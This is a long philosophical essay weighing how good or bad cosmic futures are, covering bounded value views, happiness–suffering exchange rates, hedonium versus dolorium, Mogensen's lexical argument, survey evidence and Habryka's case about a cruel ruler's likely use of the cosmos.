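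Joint aggregation avoids this problem because a tiny part of the good cancels out the headaches. It also gives an easygoing view, on which a future could contain a good deal of suffering and still be near the upper limit of value. But it faces an objection that Forethought calls scale-tipping. A cosmos with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out, has a total value of 0, the same as an empty cosmos. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises the total to 0.8, so the future counts as close to the best. Adding one tormented system instead lowers the total to −0.8, well below extinction. The fate of one star seems far too small to decide whether a future with millions of galaxies is close to the best or much worse than extinction.

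Other bounded views avoid the scale-tipping objection. On a variable-value view, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size that levels off. An extra happy solar system hardly changes the average across millions of galaxies, so it can't tip the balance. The drawback is that the value of a new life depends on how well everyone else is doing, including people it will never affect.

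### A ceiling without a floor

Even people who find it natural to limit how good a future can be tend to resist a limit on how bad it can be. Forethought tests this with "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can accept this future or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. On the symmetric curve above, a chance of about 18 per cent would be enough, because the original hell is worth −0.8 and the larger one is worth only slightly less, at −0.98.

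The results get worse near the lower bound of value, where they imply that suffering stops mattering because there is so much of it elsewhere, which is hard to believe. On separate aggregation, adding any amount of misery to a world already full of it could make that world better, as long as a little happiness was added too. On joint aggregation, it would be worth risking a vast increase in misery on a coin toss if the other outcome would bring enough happiness to cancel the misery already there.

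Suppose that value has a ceiling but no floor, and that each tormented star system subtracts another 0.8. The table applies five views to three futures, assuming that happiness and suffering weigh equally at small scales and, as before, that all good and bad uses are maximally efficient.

| View | Perfect cosmos with one tormented system | Half-good cosmos with 1% suffering | Mothballed cosmos with 1% suffering |
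|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | almost 1 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Ceiling and floor, separate | 0.2 | about 0 | −1 |
| Ceiling and floor, joint | almost 1 | almost 1 | −1 |
| Ceiling only, separate | 0.2 | about −10^20 | about −10^20 |
| Ceiling only, joint | almost 1 | almost 1 | about −10^20 |

On all these views, a cosmos left idle by the selfish ruler is worse than an empty one, but the gap ranges from a hundredth to a hundred billion billion. The two views with a floor also imply that it hardly matters how much of the cosmos a cruel ruler uses, because using one per cent is already as bad as using all of it.

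If value has a ceiling but no floor, human survival looks dangerous. A good future can add at most 1, while a future that turns every reachable system into a hell is worth about −10^22. A chance of that future greater than roughly one in 10^22 would outweigh a near-certainty of the best one, so Forethought concludes that promoting human extinction might be among the best things to do. This doesn't follow if aliens would settle the region after us and be more likely to fill it with suffering. Otherwise, anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable must raise the ceiling, accept a floor or deny that additional goods eventually stop adding value. Raising the ceiling far enough to fix the problem makes the view nearly linear, so the common-sense utopia becomes almost worthless again.

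### A ceiling on what?

The most natural bounded view caps the value of the whole universe, which is probably far larger than the region we can reach or see, and may be infinite. If so, it very likely contains vast numbers of other civilisations, and nothing people on Earth do could change the total value much. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so value would be roughly linear over the range we can affect.

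For example, if the rest of the universe already contained a thousand times as much good as humanity could create with half of its reachable resources, then on the curve above, using the second half would add 99.8 per cent as much value as using the first. People who accept the ceiling would then make almost the same choices as people who reject it, and would again rate a perfect Milky Way as about one 20-billionth as good as a perfect cosmos.

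Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results for views that don't simply add up welfare, such as average utilitarianism, on which an outcome's value is the average welfare of everyone in it. In their example, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create any number of new people at 1.5. Raising them gives the higher average, however many new people we could create. Now add 10^15 other beings with an average welfare of 0, whom neither choice affects. Raising the ten billion lifts the overall average to about 0.00002, while creating a trillion new people lifts it to about 0.0015, so creating them is now better on this view.

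As the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level view, which adds up how far each life's welfare is above or below a fixed level. That level is the background's average welfare, c, so n new lives with average welfare w contribute n × (w − c). Variable-value views converge on the same formula. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population may be larger than the future population of the region we can affect. If so, even people who care about average welfare should care a great deal about how many lives the future contains.

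The formula also has the unwelcome consequence that a cosmos under a tyrant can count as better than an empty one. If the background has an average welfare of −5 and the tyrant's subjects average −1, each of those miserable lives counts as an improvement of 4 over leaving the cosmos empty. If the background is very happy, moderately happy settlers make things worse. And if there were no background, average utilitarianism could not evaluate a completely empty universe, because there would be no lives to average.

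A view can keep the common-sense utopia near the ceiling only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, whatever is happening elsewhere. *Better Futures* objects that such a view violates stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one option can't be worse than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some.

A small example shows how the violation arises. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, depending on a coin toss that has already happened. A cautious option adds 1 in either case, for a total of 1 or 11. A bold option adds 12 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 8 if it is worth 10, for a total of 12 or 2. The bold option offers better prospects because its lower total is 2 rather than 1 and its higher total is 12 rather than 11. But the symmetric curve, applied only to the difference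 each option makes, gives the cautious option a value of 0.8 and the bold option about 0.005, so it ranks the cautious option higher.

Forethought concludes that easygoing views form a small and implausible group, because they must put a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes and add good and bad together. Each of these features has drawbacks, but so does the linear view, which rates a hundred billion wonderful lives as barely better than nothing. Anyone who finds that harder to accept than scale-tipping can reasonably keep an easygoing view.

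### Averaging across views

Most people who study these arguments will end up unsure which view is right. Forethought considers someone who gives equal credence to three views: a linear one, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with only a ceiling. Both bounded views add good and bad jointly. A choice between two gambles shows how much the view matters. The safety-focused option has a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst feasible future. On all three views, the best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0.

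| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The figures of 0.0001 and −10,000 are stand-ins for numbers that could be far more extreme. On the linear view, the upside-focused option is about twelve times as good as the safety-focused one. If value has both a ceiling and a floor, the safety-focused option is moderately better. If value has only a ceiling, the upside-focused option is a thousand times as bad as the best future is good, because it carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst future.

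Averaging down each column gives the common-sense utopia 0.533, the safety-focused option 0.53 and the upside-focused one −333. This method assumes that all three views give the same weight to the gap between extinction and the best future. That assumption is no better founded than adding pounds to yen without converting, because the 0 and the 1 were a choice of units on each view, and nothing in the views makes those units match.

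One could instead assume that the views agree on how much worse the worst future is than extinction, or on the whole range from worst to best. Variance normalisation rescales each view so that the standard deviation of value over all the outcomes someone expects is 1. The pairwise method compares two views at a time. The linear view and the ceiling-only view treat suffering the same way, so the method gives the worst future a value of −10,000 on both, which raises the linear value of the best future to 10,000. The two bounded views treat happiness the same way, so the best future stays at 1 on both.

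With the figures above, these methods give the following averages. Extinction is 0 in every row, and only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| What the three views share | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Variance, if all four outcomes are equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
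| Variance, if the worst has a 1% chance and the others 33% each | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

Forethought's own calculations strongly favour safety on the first method, narrowly favour it on variance, and strongly favour the upside-focused option on the pairwise method. The two variance rows show that the variance result is sensitive to how likely the worst future is. When that future is rare, it adds less to the spread of the ceiling-only view, so rescaling gives that view more weight and safety wins.

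Forethought rejects methods that set the gap between two extreme futures equal across views of value, because the weight each view gets then depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the region we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, that made the best future over a billion times better. Anyone who held the gap between extinction and the best future fixed would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its earlier weight, just because more turned out to be at stake.

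Under the variance and pairwise methods, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. Forethought therefore suggests that linear views should have the most influence on choices between futures that are all better than extinction. It also records the reply that, if we had to assign influence before knowing what kind of world we lived in, the best allocation for a linear view would concentrate its influence on worlds where people could create far more value than they can here, perhaps an infinite amount. That would leave it little influence in our world. The choice of method can matter more than any fact about the ruler when we weigh a 10 per cent risk of a monstrous one, but philosophers have not agreed on a method, or even on whether such comparisons make sense.

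### Small numbers and missing losses

Forethought also supports its case for fussiness with a simple model in which a future's value is the product of independent factors, which might include how people treat digital minds, how well they understand wellbeing and how they divide up space. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so with N factors the average future is worth 2^−N. With five factors, the average is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

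No combination of these factors gives a value below 0, so the model can't represent a future worse than an empty cosmos. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *No Easy Eutopia* with MacAskill, acknowledged in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) that the series doesn't discuss negative futures. Moorhouse said this was to keep the argument focused on making good futures better, not because such futures are unlikely or unimportant. But negative futures are the main thing to get right when comparing cruel rule with extinction. Multiplying the factors also handles these futures badly, because two negative factors would give a positive value and a future both cruel and unjust could count as good.

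The model also implies that if value depends on a hundred independent factors, correcting one of them still leaves a future with almost none of the available value. People who want to improve the future can achieve more where only a few factors matter, or where one change, such as better moral reasoning, improves many of them together.

Small numbers on this scale can also be misleading. Moorhouse points out that the joy, freedom and discovery in a future worth 0.00001 would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. The number only measures how far that future falls short of the best feasible one. An empty cosmos and a magnificent solar system may fall equally short, to many decimal places, but the solar system would still be far better to live in or to bring about.

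Forethought compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. A reader in the same discussion objected that society is more like a ship that never lands, and that we should care about the waters it passes through. Moorhouse agreed that the voyage itself matters, and that the value of a society at one time might depend on its history. If so, adding up what each parcel of resources produces leaves out the effect of that history. A galaxy that a tyrant's heirs eventually govern well could be worth less than an identical galaxy whose settlers never had a tyrant.

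## How much flourishing does it take to outweigh a given share of suffering?

Suppose settlers devote 60 per cent of the reachable cosmos to flourishing and leave 39 per cent idle, while a cruel minority uses the last 1 per cent, about 200 million galaxies, to produce suffering. On the simple formula, this future is worth 0.6 − 0.01 × r, where r is the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. At a rate of 1, it is worth 0.59. At a rate of 60, it is exactly as good as an empty cosmos, and at any higher rate it is worse.

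The break-even rate is simply the good share divided by the bad share. The table gives it for some other combinations.

| Good share | Bad share 10% | Bad share 1% | Bad share 0.01% | Bad share one billionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 9,000 | 900 million |
| 60% | 6 | 60 | 6,000 | 600 million |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 million |

The break-even exchange rate is the good share divided by the bad share, so cutting the bad share to a tenth raises it as much as multiplying the good share by ten. A good share of 60 per cent can't even double, but the bad share can keep shrinking. At an exchange rate of 1,000, a future with a 60 per cent good share is worth −9.4 if the bad share is 1 per cent, but 0.5 if the bad share is 0.01 per cent. Even a bad share of one billionth of the reachable cosmos would be about 20 galaxies.

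These figures assume that a joule of energy can produce as much happiness as suffering, which is a claim about engineering. They also assume an exchange rate, which is a moral judgement about how much each unit of happiness or suffering matters once it exists. Finally, they assume that this rate is the same at every scale, which is false on views that cap the value of good things and bad things separately.

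### Is pain cheaper to make than pleasure?

Very little of the sun's energy goes into feeling anything. Life on Earth captures a tiny part of it, and animal nervous systems use less still. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) points out that advanced computers could run copies of those nervous systems for a fraction of the energy, and that someone who cared only about pleasure could strip the software down to whatever produces the most of it. Shulman calls hardware optimised in this way "hedonium", and hardware optimised for pain "dolorium". If a civilisation put a noticeable part of its resources into either, the pleasures and pains of all humans and animals would be negligible by comparison. For a utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain, the value of settling a galaxy would then be roughly

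(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D),

where H is the pleasure that hedonium produces per joule and D is the pain that dolorium produces per joule.

Shulman expects by default that H equals D. Pleasure and pain seem to need the same kinds of machinery, such as links to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, so they should take about the same resources to run. The worst human pains seem much stronger than the best pleasures, but Shulman attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury ends every future chance to reproduce, while a single sexual encounter adds only a little to reproductive success, so natural selection favoured animals that felt more pain from injury than pleasure from sex. Hedonium doesn't have to guide an animal's behaviour, so its designers could set pleasure to the maximum. If H equals D, the future needs only moderately more hedonium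 than dolorium to be good on this view. Weak benevolence, or some people's desire for their own pleasure, might be enough to bring that about.

In the comments, a reader called Gwern objected that many more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasant states may be harder to create and maintain. Stimulating a nerve can cause horrific pain, while pleasure is difficult to induce. Shulman replied that evolution wired damage directly to pain because damage is easy to detect at a particular spot on the body, and that artificial minds need not copy this wiring. Gwern then distinguished between minds cut off from the world and minds that know the truth about it. If a mind is happy only when the world is really going well, making it happy requires making the world go well, which takes much more than adjusting the mind.

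If flourishing involves more than pleasure, a flourishing society probably takes more resources to create than dolorium does, even if hedonium doesn't. Friendship requires other people and discovery requires something to discover, while torment requires only a mind that can suffer.

Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the claim is clear enough to assess. He asks us to imagine someone wondering whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We couldn't answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One academic proposal is to measure pleasure and pain in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a subject can detect. An experiment might count these in people, but it is unclear what they would be in a fish, let alone in optimised hardware. The total might also seem misleading for a machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible, since it might be enormous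 without the machine suffering very badly.

Shulman's comparison also covers only the energy that finished hardware uses. Knutsson points out that hardware for pain might take fewer resources to build, or be easier to create, than hardware for pleasure. A difference in the resources needed for construction would hardly matter if the hardware ran for billions of years, but it would matter a great deal if designers learned how to make dolorium and never learned how to make hedonium.

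Efficiency also differs from intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce vast numbers of faint pleasures rather than a few intense ones, so H could equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. This matters on views that treat the most intense suffering as a special case.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022) accepts that dying usually harmed our ancestors' reproductive prospects more than any single success helped them, but questions whether pleasure is the opposite of pain. Perhaps people act mainly to relieve cravings and discomfort, and the best possible state is one with no disturbance at all, as some followers of Epicurus held. Hedonium could then be no better than perfect calm. The reply adds that our limited experience is a reason for caution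 in judging both pleasure and suffering, because most of us have never come close to the worst possible suffering either.

It also argues that intense suffering seems to have been adaptive in the past, so a highly competitive future might favour beings driven by it. This claim is about what will exist, so it affects estimates of the size of the bad share but not H or D.

Shulman's evolutionary argument weakens one reason for thinking that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure, because human experience is poor evidence about optimised machines. But it gives no reason to think that the two take equal resources. At most, it leaves us not knowing which takes fewer.

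### What unequal costs do to the break-even rate

If H and D differ, the break-even rate becomes

(good share ÷ bad share) × (H ÷ D).

The table applies this to the future with a good share of 60 per cent and a bad share of 1 per cent.

| Suffering per joule, compared with happiness per joule | Break-even exchange rate |
|---|---|
| A thousandth as much | 60,000 |
| A tenth as much | 600 |
| The same | 60 |
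| Ten times as much | 6 |
| A thousand times as much | 0.06 |

The top and bottom rows don't require any strange facts about pleasure and pain. Suppose the people who hold the good share lead ordinary happy lives, which produce happiness a thousandth as efficiently as hedonium, while the cruel minority builds dolorium. The future is then worse than an empty cosmos even for someone who thinks happiness matters ten times as much as suffering. If instead the good share goes to hedonium, and the suffering is a by-product produced a thousandth as efficiently as by dolorium, the future is better than an empty one at any exchange rate below 60,000. Whether the people who control the bad share cause suffering on purpose could therefore matter more than whether they hold 1 per cent of the cosmos or 10.

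Someone who is unsure how dolorium's output per joule compares with hedonium's can't just take an average, because the result depends on which output is held fixed. Suppose dolorium is equally likely to produce ten times as much per joule as hedonium or a tenth as much. If we fix hedonium's output at 1, dolorium's average output is 5.05, and the break-even rate falls from 60 to about 12. If we fix dolorium's output at 1 instead, hedonium's average is 5.05, and the break-even rate rises to about 303. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer either choice.

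### Counting happiness and suffering equally

On a symmetric view, the exchange rate is 1, so flourishing offsets an equal amount of suffering. The argument starts with one person who considers an hour of joy followed by an hour of misery exactly neutral overall. That judgment seems to settle how the two compare for that person, and an outsider who gives the misery extra weight overrules the only person affected. Classical utilitarians apply the same rate to gains and losses that fall on different people. Shulman adds that people who had felt both the most extreme pains and the most extreme pleasures would probably give less extra weight to pain than people do now.

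A trade-off between joy and misery that holds within one life may not hold across many. Christopher Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, separates two questions: whether equal quantities of good and bad things count equally in how well a person's life goes, and whether equal quantities of well-being and ill-being count equally morally. Someone could accept the first kind of equality and reject the second, because joy can make up for misery in one life in a way that it can't when somebody else gets the joy.

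Cosmic futures pose a problem for symmetric views. On these views, a cosmos with 51 per cent flourishing and 49 per cent suffering is better than an empty one, although it contains almost ten billion galaxies of the worst suffering that anyone could devise. As the Center for Reducing Suffering notes, moral symmetry implies that it can be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. This implication remains even if, as defenders usually reply, nobody should do this in practice or the example is unrealistic. Calling the example unrealistic is also less convincing than usual here, because we are trying to evaluate a cosmos that holds both happy galaxies and tormented ones.

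### Giving suffering extra weight

The philosopher Karl Popper, quoted in the bioethics article *Compassionate Principlism*, wrote that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal" for help. He saw no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. This thought is hard to resist when we compare a person in agony with a contented person who could be happier still. A weighted view reflects this by requiring, say, 20 units of flourishing to outweigh one unit of suffering. On such a view, a wonderful life can still be worth a few headaches, which it couldn't be if only suffering counted.

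However, at a rate of 20, a life with 95 per cent happiness and 5 per cent equally intense suffering is worse than no life at all, since 95 − (20 × 5) = −5, even though the person living it might be very glad of it. Enough happiness can also still outweigh torture at this rate. The cosmos with 200 million tormented galaxies is still worth 0.4, so anyone who rejects the symmetric view because it trades some people's agony for other people's joy has the same reason to reject this one. It is also hard to see why the rate should be 20 rather than 10 or 100.

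The meaning of an exchange rate between pain and joy depends on the units used to measure them. Suppose someone would accept a minute of a certain pain only for a hundred minutes of a certain joy. We could describe the pain as a hundred times as intense and set the exchange rate at 1, or describe the two as equally intense and set the rate at 100. Shulman proposed distinguishing traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by the trades they would make between hedonium and dolorium (matter optimized to produce pleasure and suffering, respectively). Knutsson objects that this conflates two disagreements. If two people refuse the same trade, one may think that pain takes fewer resources to produce, while the other thinks that it counts for more. The break-even calculation gives the same answer for both, but new evidence about hardware should change only the first person's mind.

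David Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* describes a hypothetical person, Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single hour of flourishing. Her exchange rate depends on the kind of suffering, so to apply her values to the cosmos, we would need to know what kind of suffering the part ruled by bad actors would contain.

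### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Some people believe that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering. On a lexical view, suffering beyond some threshold takes absolute priority, but happiness can still outweigh milder pains, and it matters when two futures contain the same amount of the worst suffering. According to another Center for Reducing Suffering article, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius held that nothing good can outweigh certain kinds of suffering, and several other philosophers have supported negative utilitarianism or something close to it.

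One argument for such views is that some beings in extreme agony would insist that nothing could ever compensate for it. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that anyone who calls the whole outcome satisfactory on balance must override that judgement, whereas declining to create a happy being overrides no one's judgement. But a person may say during the agony that nothing could be worth it, and years later that life was worth it after all. The argument works only if the earlier judgement takes precedence over the later one.

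Andreas Mogensen (2022) gives a more formal argument in *The weight of suffering*, without endorsing its conclusion. Like the scale of gambles, the argument assumes completeness and transitivity, but for populations instead of prospects. It also assumes separability, which here means that adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.

There are two further premises. Call a life "lousy" if it is almost but not quite worth living.

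1. Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
2. However many excellent lives we add to the world, adding enough lousy lives alongside them makes the world worse overall.

Mogensen first shows that even one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as, say, a million lousy ones. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as two million lousy ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten million billion lousy ones, which contradicts premise 1.

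By premise 2, for any number of excellent lives, some number of lousy lives outweighs them. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives combined, so it outweighs the excellent lives too. No amount of happiness can therefore justify adding one tortured life to the world.

If this conclusion is right, every entry in the break-even tables is too low. A cosmos of 20 billion perfect galaxies would be worse than an empty one if it also contained one life of torture. Many people consider this a decisive objection, because such a life is almost certain to occur if humanity survives, and extinction would then seem better than survival. Mogensen notes that we could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. That might help with ordinary misfortune, but it helps little with a future in which a sadist controls whole galaxies. Mogensen also points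 out that the conclusion only ranks outcomes, and that we may have other reasons to preserve humanity.

Rejecting the argument has costs as well:

| What to give up | What follows |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, still outweighs any amount of happiness |
| Separability | The value of creating people can depend on distant or long-dead people whom the choice doesn't affect |
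| Premise 1 | Ten billion lives of unrelieved agony can be better than a vast number of lives that are almost worth living |
| Premise 2 | Some excellent lives justify adding any number of lousy ones |

Giving up completeness helps less than it seems to, because ten billion tortured lives would be a tiny share of the expected future population. Mogensen cites one estimate that we should expect about 10^28 future people. If each had only a one in 10^18 chance of a tortured life, we should expect ten billion such lives.

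Premise 2 may be the easiest to give up. One view that rejects it gives each life two scores, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains, and compares the trivial totals only when the deep totals are equal. Enough excellent lives could then outweigh a tortured one, but no number of lousy lives could outweigh an excellent one. Premise 2 also affects how we judge the present world. About 20 billion chickens and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish are alive at any time, and many animals may have lives that are slightly worse than nothing. If premise 2 is true, those lives together could easily outweigh all human happiness.

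Lexical views also have to explain where the threshold lies. A series of lives can start with a tortured one and get slightly better at each step until it reaches a lousy one. If enough lives at each step are worse than one life at the step before, then by transitivity enough lousy lives are worse than the tortured one. A defender of the threshold must say that, at some step, one life is worse than any number of slightly better lives. If the threshold is high, the view implies that we should accept vast amounts of suffering just below it to prevent a tiny amount above it. If the threshold is low, almost any realistic future crosses it, and happiness hardly ever affects the ranking.

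Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose joy depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, draws many readers to a lexical view. Some citizens learn of the child and walk away. Mogensen suggests that we sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child, not because we think no happiness could outweigh the child's misery. He also considers a case in which the child lives in a distant country and Omelas didn't cause the misery, but the city would have to be destroyed to relieve it. Mogensen no longer finds it obvious that Omelas should be destroyed in that case. In a divided cosmos, it may likewise matter whether the happy galaxies depend on the tormented ones or merely exist at the same time.

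### What exchange rates do people accept?

In one study from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 474 participants in the United States considered a world of 1,000 people, some with extremely positive experiences, like falling in love, and the others with extremely negative ones, like torture. They said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 75 per cent, or three happy people for each unhappy one. It was the same when the question was about happy and unhappy periods within each person's life.

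Perhaps participants thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. Another study therefore used mild feelings. Its 278 participants were told that the happy and unhappy feelings were equally intense, and that the people concerned would consider an hour of each to be exactly neutral. The average answer fell to about 61 per cent happy people, or roughly one and a half for each unhappy person. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51.

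The table lists these results alongside those of three smaller surveys. Caviola and colleagues describe one, by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes the other two.

| Question | Participants | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many happy people per unhappy one make a world better than nothing? (extreme feelings) | 474 | About 3 on average |
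| The same, for people or for periods of life, with mild feelings of equal intensity | 278 | About 1.5 on average |
| How many happy people per unhappy one before you would press a button to create a new world? | 172 | About 100 on average |
| How many minutes of intense pleasure for one person would justify a minute of similarly intense pain for another? | 14, split or shared with a second version | At least 800 |
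| How many extra happy years would make you accept a minute of extreme suffering? | 99 | About 45% said no number would |

In the second version of Rozin and Royzman's question, the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, and all but one participant said no number of people would be enough. Questions about what people would do, such as whether they would press a button, get higher answers than questions about which worlds are good. Someone might refuse to press the button because they think it is wrong to hurt one stranger for another's pleasure, but still think the resulting world would be better.

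The averages can mislead because percentages can't go above 100, so an average hides how extreme the highest exchange rates are. In the first study, a person with a rate of 1 would answer 50 per cent, and a person with a rate of 9,999 would answer 99.99 per cent. Their average answer is about 75 per cent, which corresponds to a rate of 3, far from either person's view. David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the research for The Unjournal, reports that one evaluator similarly objected that an average of very different moral positions may not be anyone's view.

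The other evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suspects the wording produced the asymmetry. The survey asked what would make a world positive. If it had asked what would make a world negative, people might have required a large majority to be unhappy. That would mean they weigh happiness and suffering equally but hesitate to judge worlds near the middle. Some of the survey's other results fit this suggestion. When 157 participants judged adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives, they rated adding an extremely happy person about as good as adding an extremely unhappy person was bad.

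A further study by Caviola and colleagues suggests that people weren't doing the arithmetic. Its 356 participants saw a scale from −100 for the worst suffering to +100 for the greatest bliss, with −1 and +1 for very mild feelings. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the unhappy ones were in extreme misery, participants wanted 82 per cent to be happy. Such a world has 82 units of happiness for every 1,800 units of suffering, so the implied exchange rate is about 0.05. When the happy people were in bliss and the unhappy ones were only mildly unhappy, participants still wanted 62 per cent to be happy, which implies a rate of about 160. Most likely, many participants wanted a comfortable majority to be happy and paid little attention to how happy or unhappy anyone was.

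### From a thousand people to billions of galaxies

Even a small departure from symmetry can change the verdict. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and the total for the present world turns negative. The cosmos with a 60 per cent good share and a 1 per cent bad share is less sensitive to the rate. It is clearly better than an empty one at a rate of 1.5 or 3, but worse at 100. The verdict therefore depends on which survey question supplies the rate. Participants who said that no number would be enough would reject that cosmos whatever its good share.

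Caviola and colleagues also asked about larger populations with several Earth-like planets and ample resources. People tended to prefer 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. People preferred smaller unhappy populations to larger ones, and more strongly as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that people would probably give even more priority to preventing suffering at astronomical scales, and argues that governments that aim to represent the public should take this into account.

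Taken literally, those answers imply that the exchange rate rises with the size of the population, and that once a civilisation is large enough, extra happy people make things worse. Filling a second galaxy with flourishing would then be a mistake even if nobody suffered. But some participants may have been thinking about overpopulation despite the instructions, and no one can reliably intuit the difference between a billion people and ten billion, let alone between one galaxy and a billion. Reinstein reports that in another of the studies, at most about a third of participants could work out that two populations had the same total happiness.

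Surveys like these can still show whether a view is common and how much people's judgements depend on the wording, but not whether the view is correct. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that if evolution biased us against suffering, it probably also gave us a strong bias towards existing, which would make us too ready to believe that happiness can outweigh suffering. We can't correct for either bias without already having some idea of the right rate.

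Althaus proposes asking the same people about thirty different trade-offs, varying the kind of suffering, its intensity and the number of beings. One sample question asks how many happy inhabitants a utopia would need before you would create it, if it also contained 100 people in extreme suffering. If people who give high numbers in some cases also give high numbers in the others, each person has something like a general exchange rate, even if nobody can state it in objective units. Althaus concedes that many people would be guessing at their numbers, but thinks this is often better than guessing at the whole decision. An answer of 6,000 to the sample question implies a rate of 60 happy inhabitants per suffering person, the break-even rate for the cosmos with a good share of 60 per cent and a bad share of 1 per cent.

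## What would a cruel or indifferent ruler do with the cosmos?

If one person came to control everything within reach, the good share and the bad share would depend on what that person wanted. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gave an optimistic account in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026). He wrote it quickly and hoped someone would later make the case better. He uses Putin as an example of a leader most readers already think wicked.

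Habryka's claim is narrower than the title suggests. He imagines a ruler who has nothing left to fear, can learn any fact and become wiser, and has an AI system that carries out what the ruler would want after that learning and growth. He concedes that events would probably go much less sensibly if such a person really gained power. He doesn't assume that all intelligent minds come to agree about morality, and he allows that even humans might still disagree widely. He also doesn't want to reward whoever races fastest. If someone took control of the future by endangering everyone, he thinks it might be right to have committed in advance to destroying everything rather than handing it over.

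### Why the cruelty might stop

In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that every ruler depends on a coalition of supporters. A ruler with a small coalition stays in power by buying off cronies, crushing rivals and keeping everyone else too weak to revolt. A kinder person in the same position would have to do much the same or lose power. Habryka infers that a dictator's crimes are poor evidence of what the dictator enjoys.

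A ruler without rivals would no longer need to do any of this. The ruler's remaining wishes would mostly be ordinary ones, such as the happiness of friends and family, beautiful surroundings, a prosperous country and plenty of admiration. Making people miserable would not make them admire the ruler more.

The ruler might still have grudges. Someone who hated a man called Bob could keep him on Earth and torture him forever, and do the same to thousands of other enemies. This would be monstrous, but it would use almost none of the cosmos's resources. Bostrom's figures of 10^10 people per star and 10^22 reachable stars imply that the cosmos could hold 10^32 people, so ten thousand victims would be one person in 10^28. To use a noticeable share of resources on revenge, the ruler would have to create new victims. Habryka thinks that few people would want trillions of copies of Bob to torture,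 because it is far from obvious that hurting the copies would hurt Bob.

Suffering could also arise as a by-product, as it does in factory farming. Habryka answers that the ideal "cow" for producing meat would be a mass of muscle and fat cells, or an industrial process, with no brain to feel anything. Like the machines in *Losing the Future*, a system designed from scratch would not need to feel pain. If some suffering remained, a ruler who cared even slightly about it could have the system redesigned.

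All of this keeps the bad share small, but a future better than an empty cosmos also needs a good share. Habryka expects one mainly because nearly everyone wants children who have children of their own, which would fill the cosmos in time. He accepts that some people would want only to live quietly and then die. Their cosmos would be nearly empty unless they handed the galaxies to somebody who cared about them.

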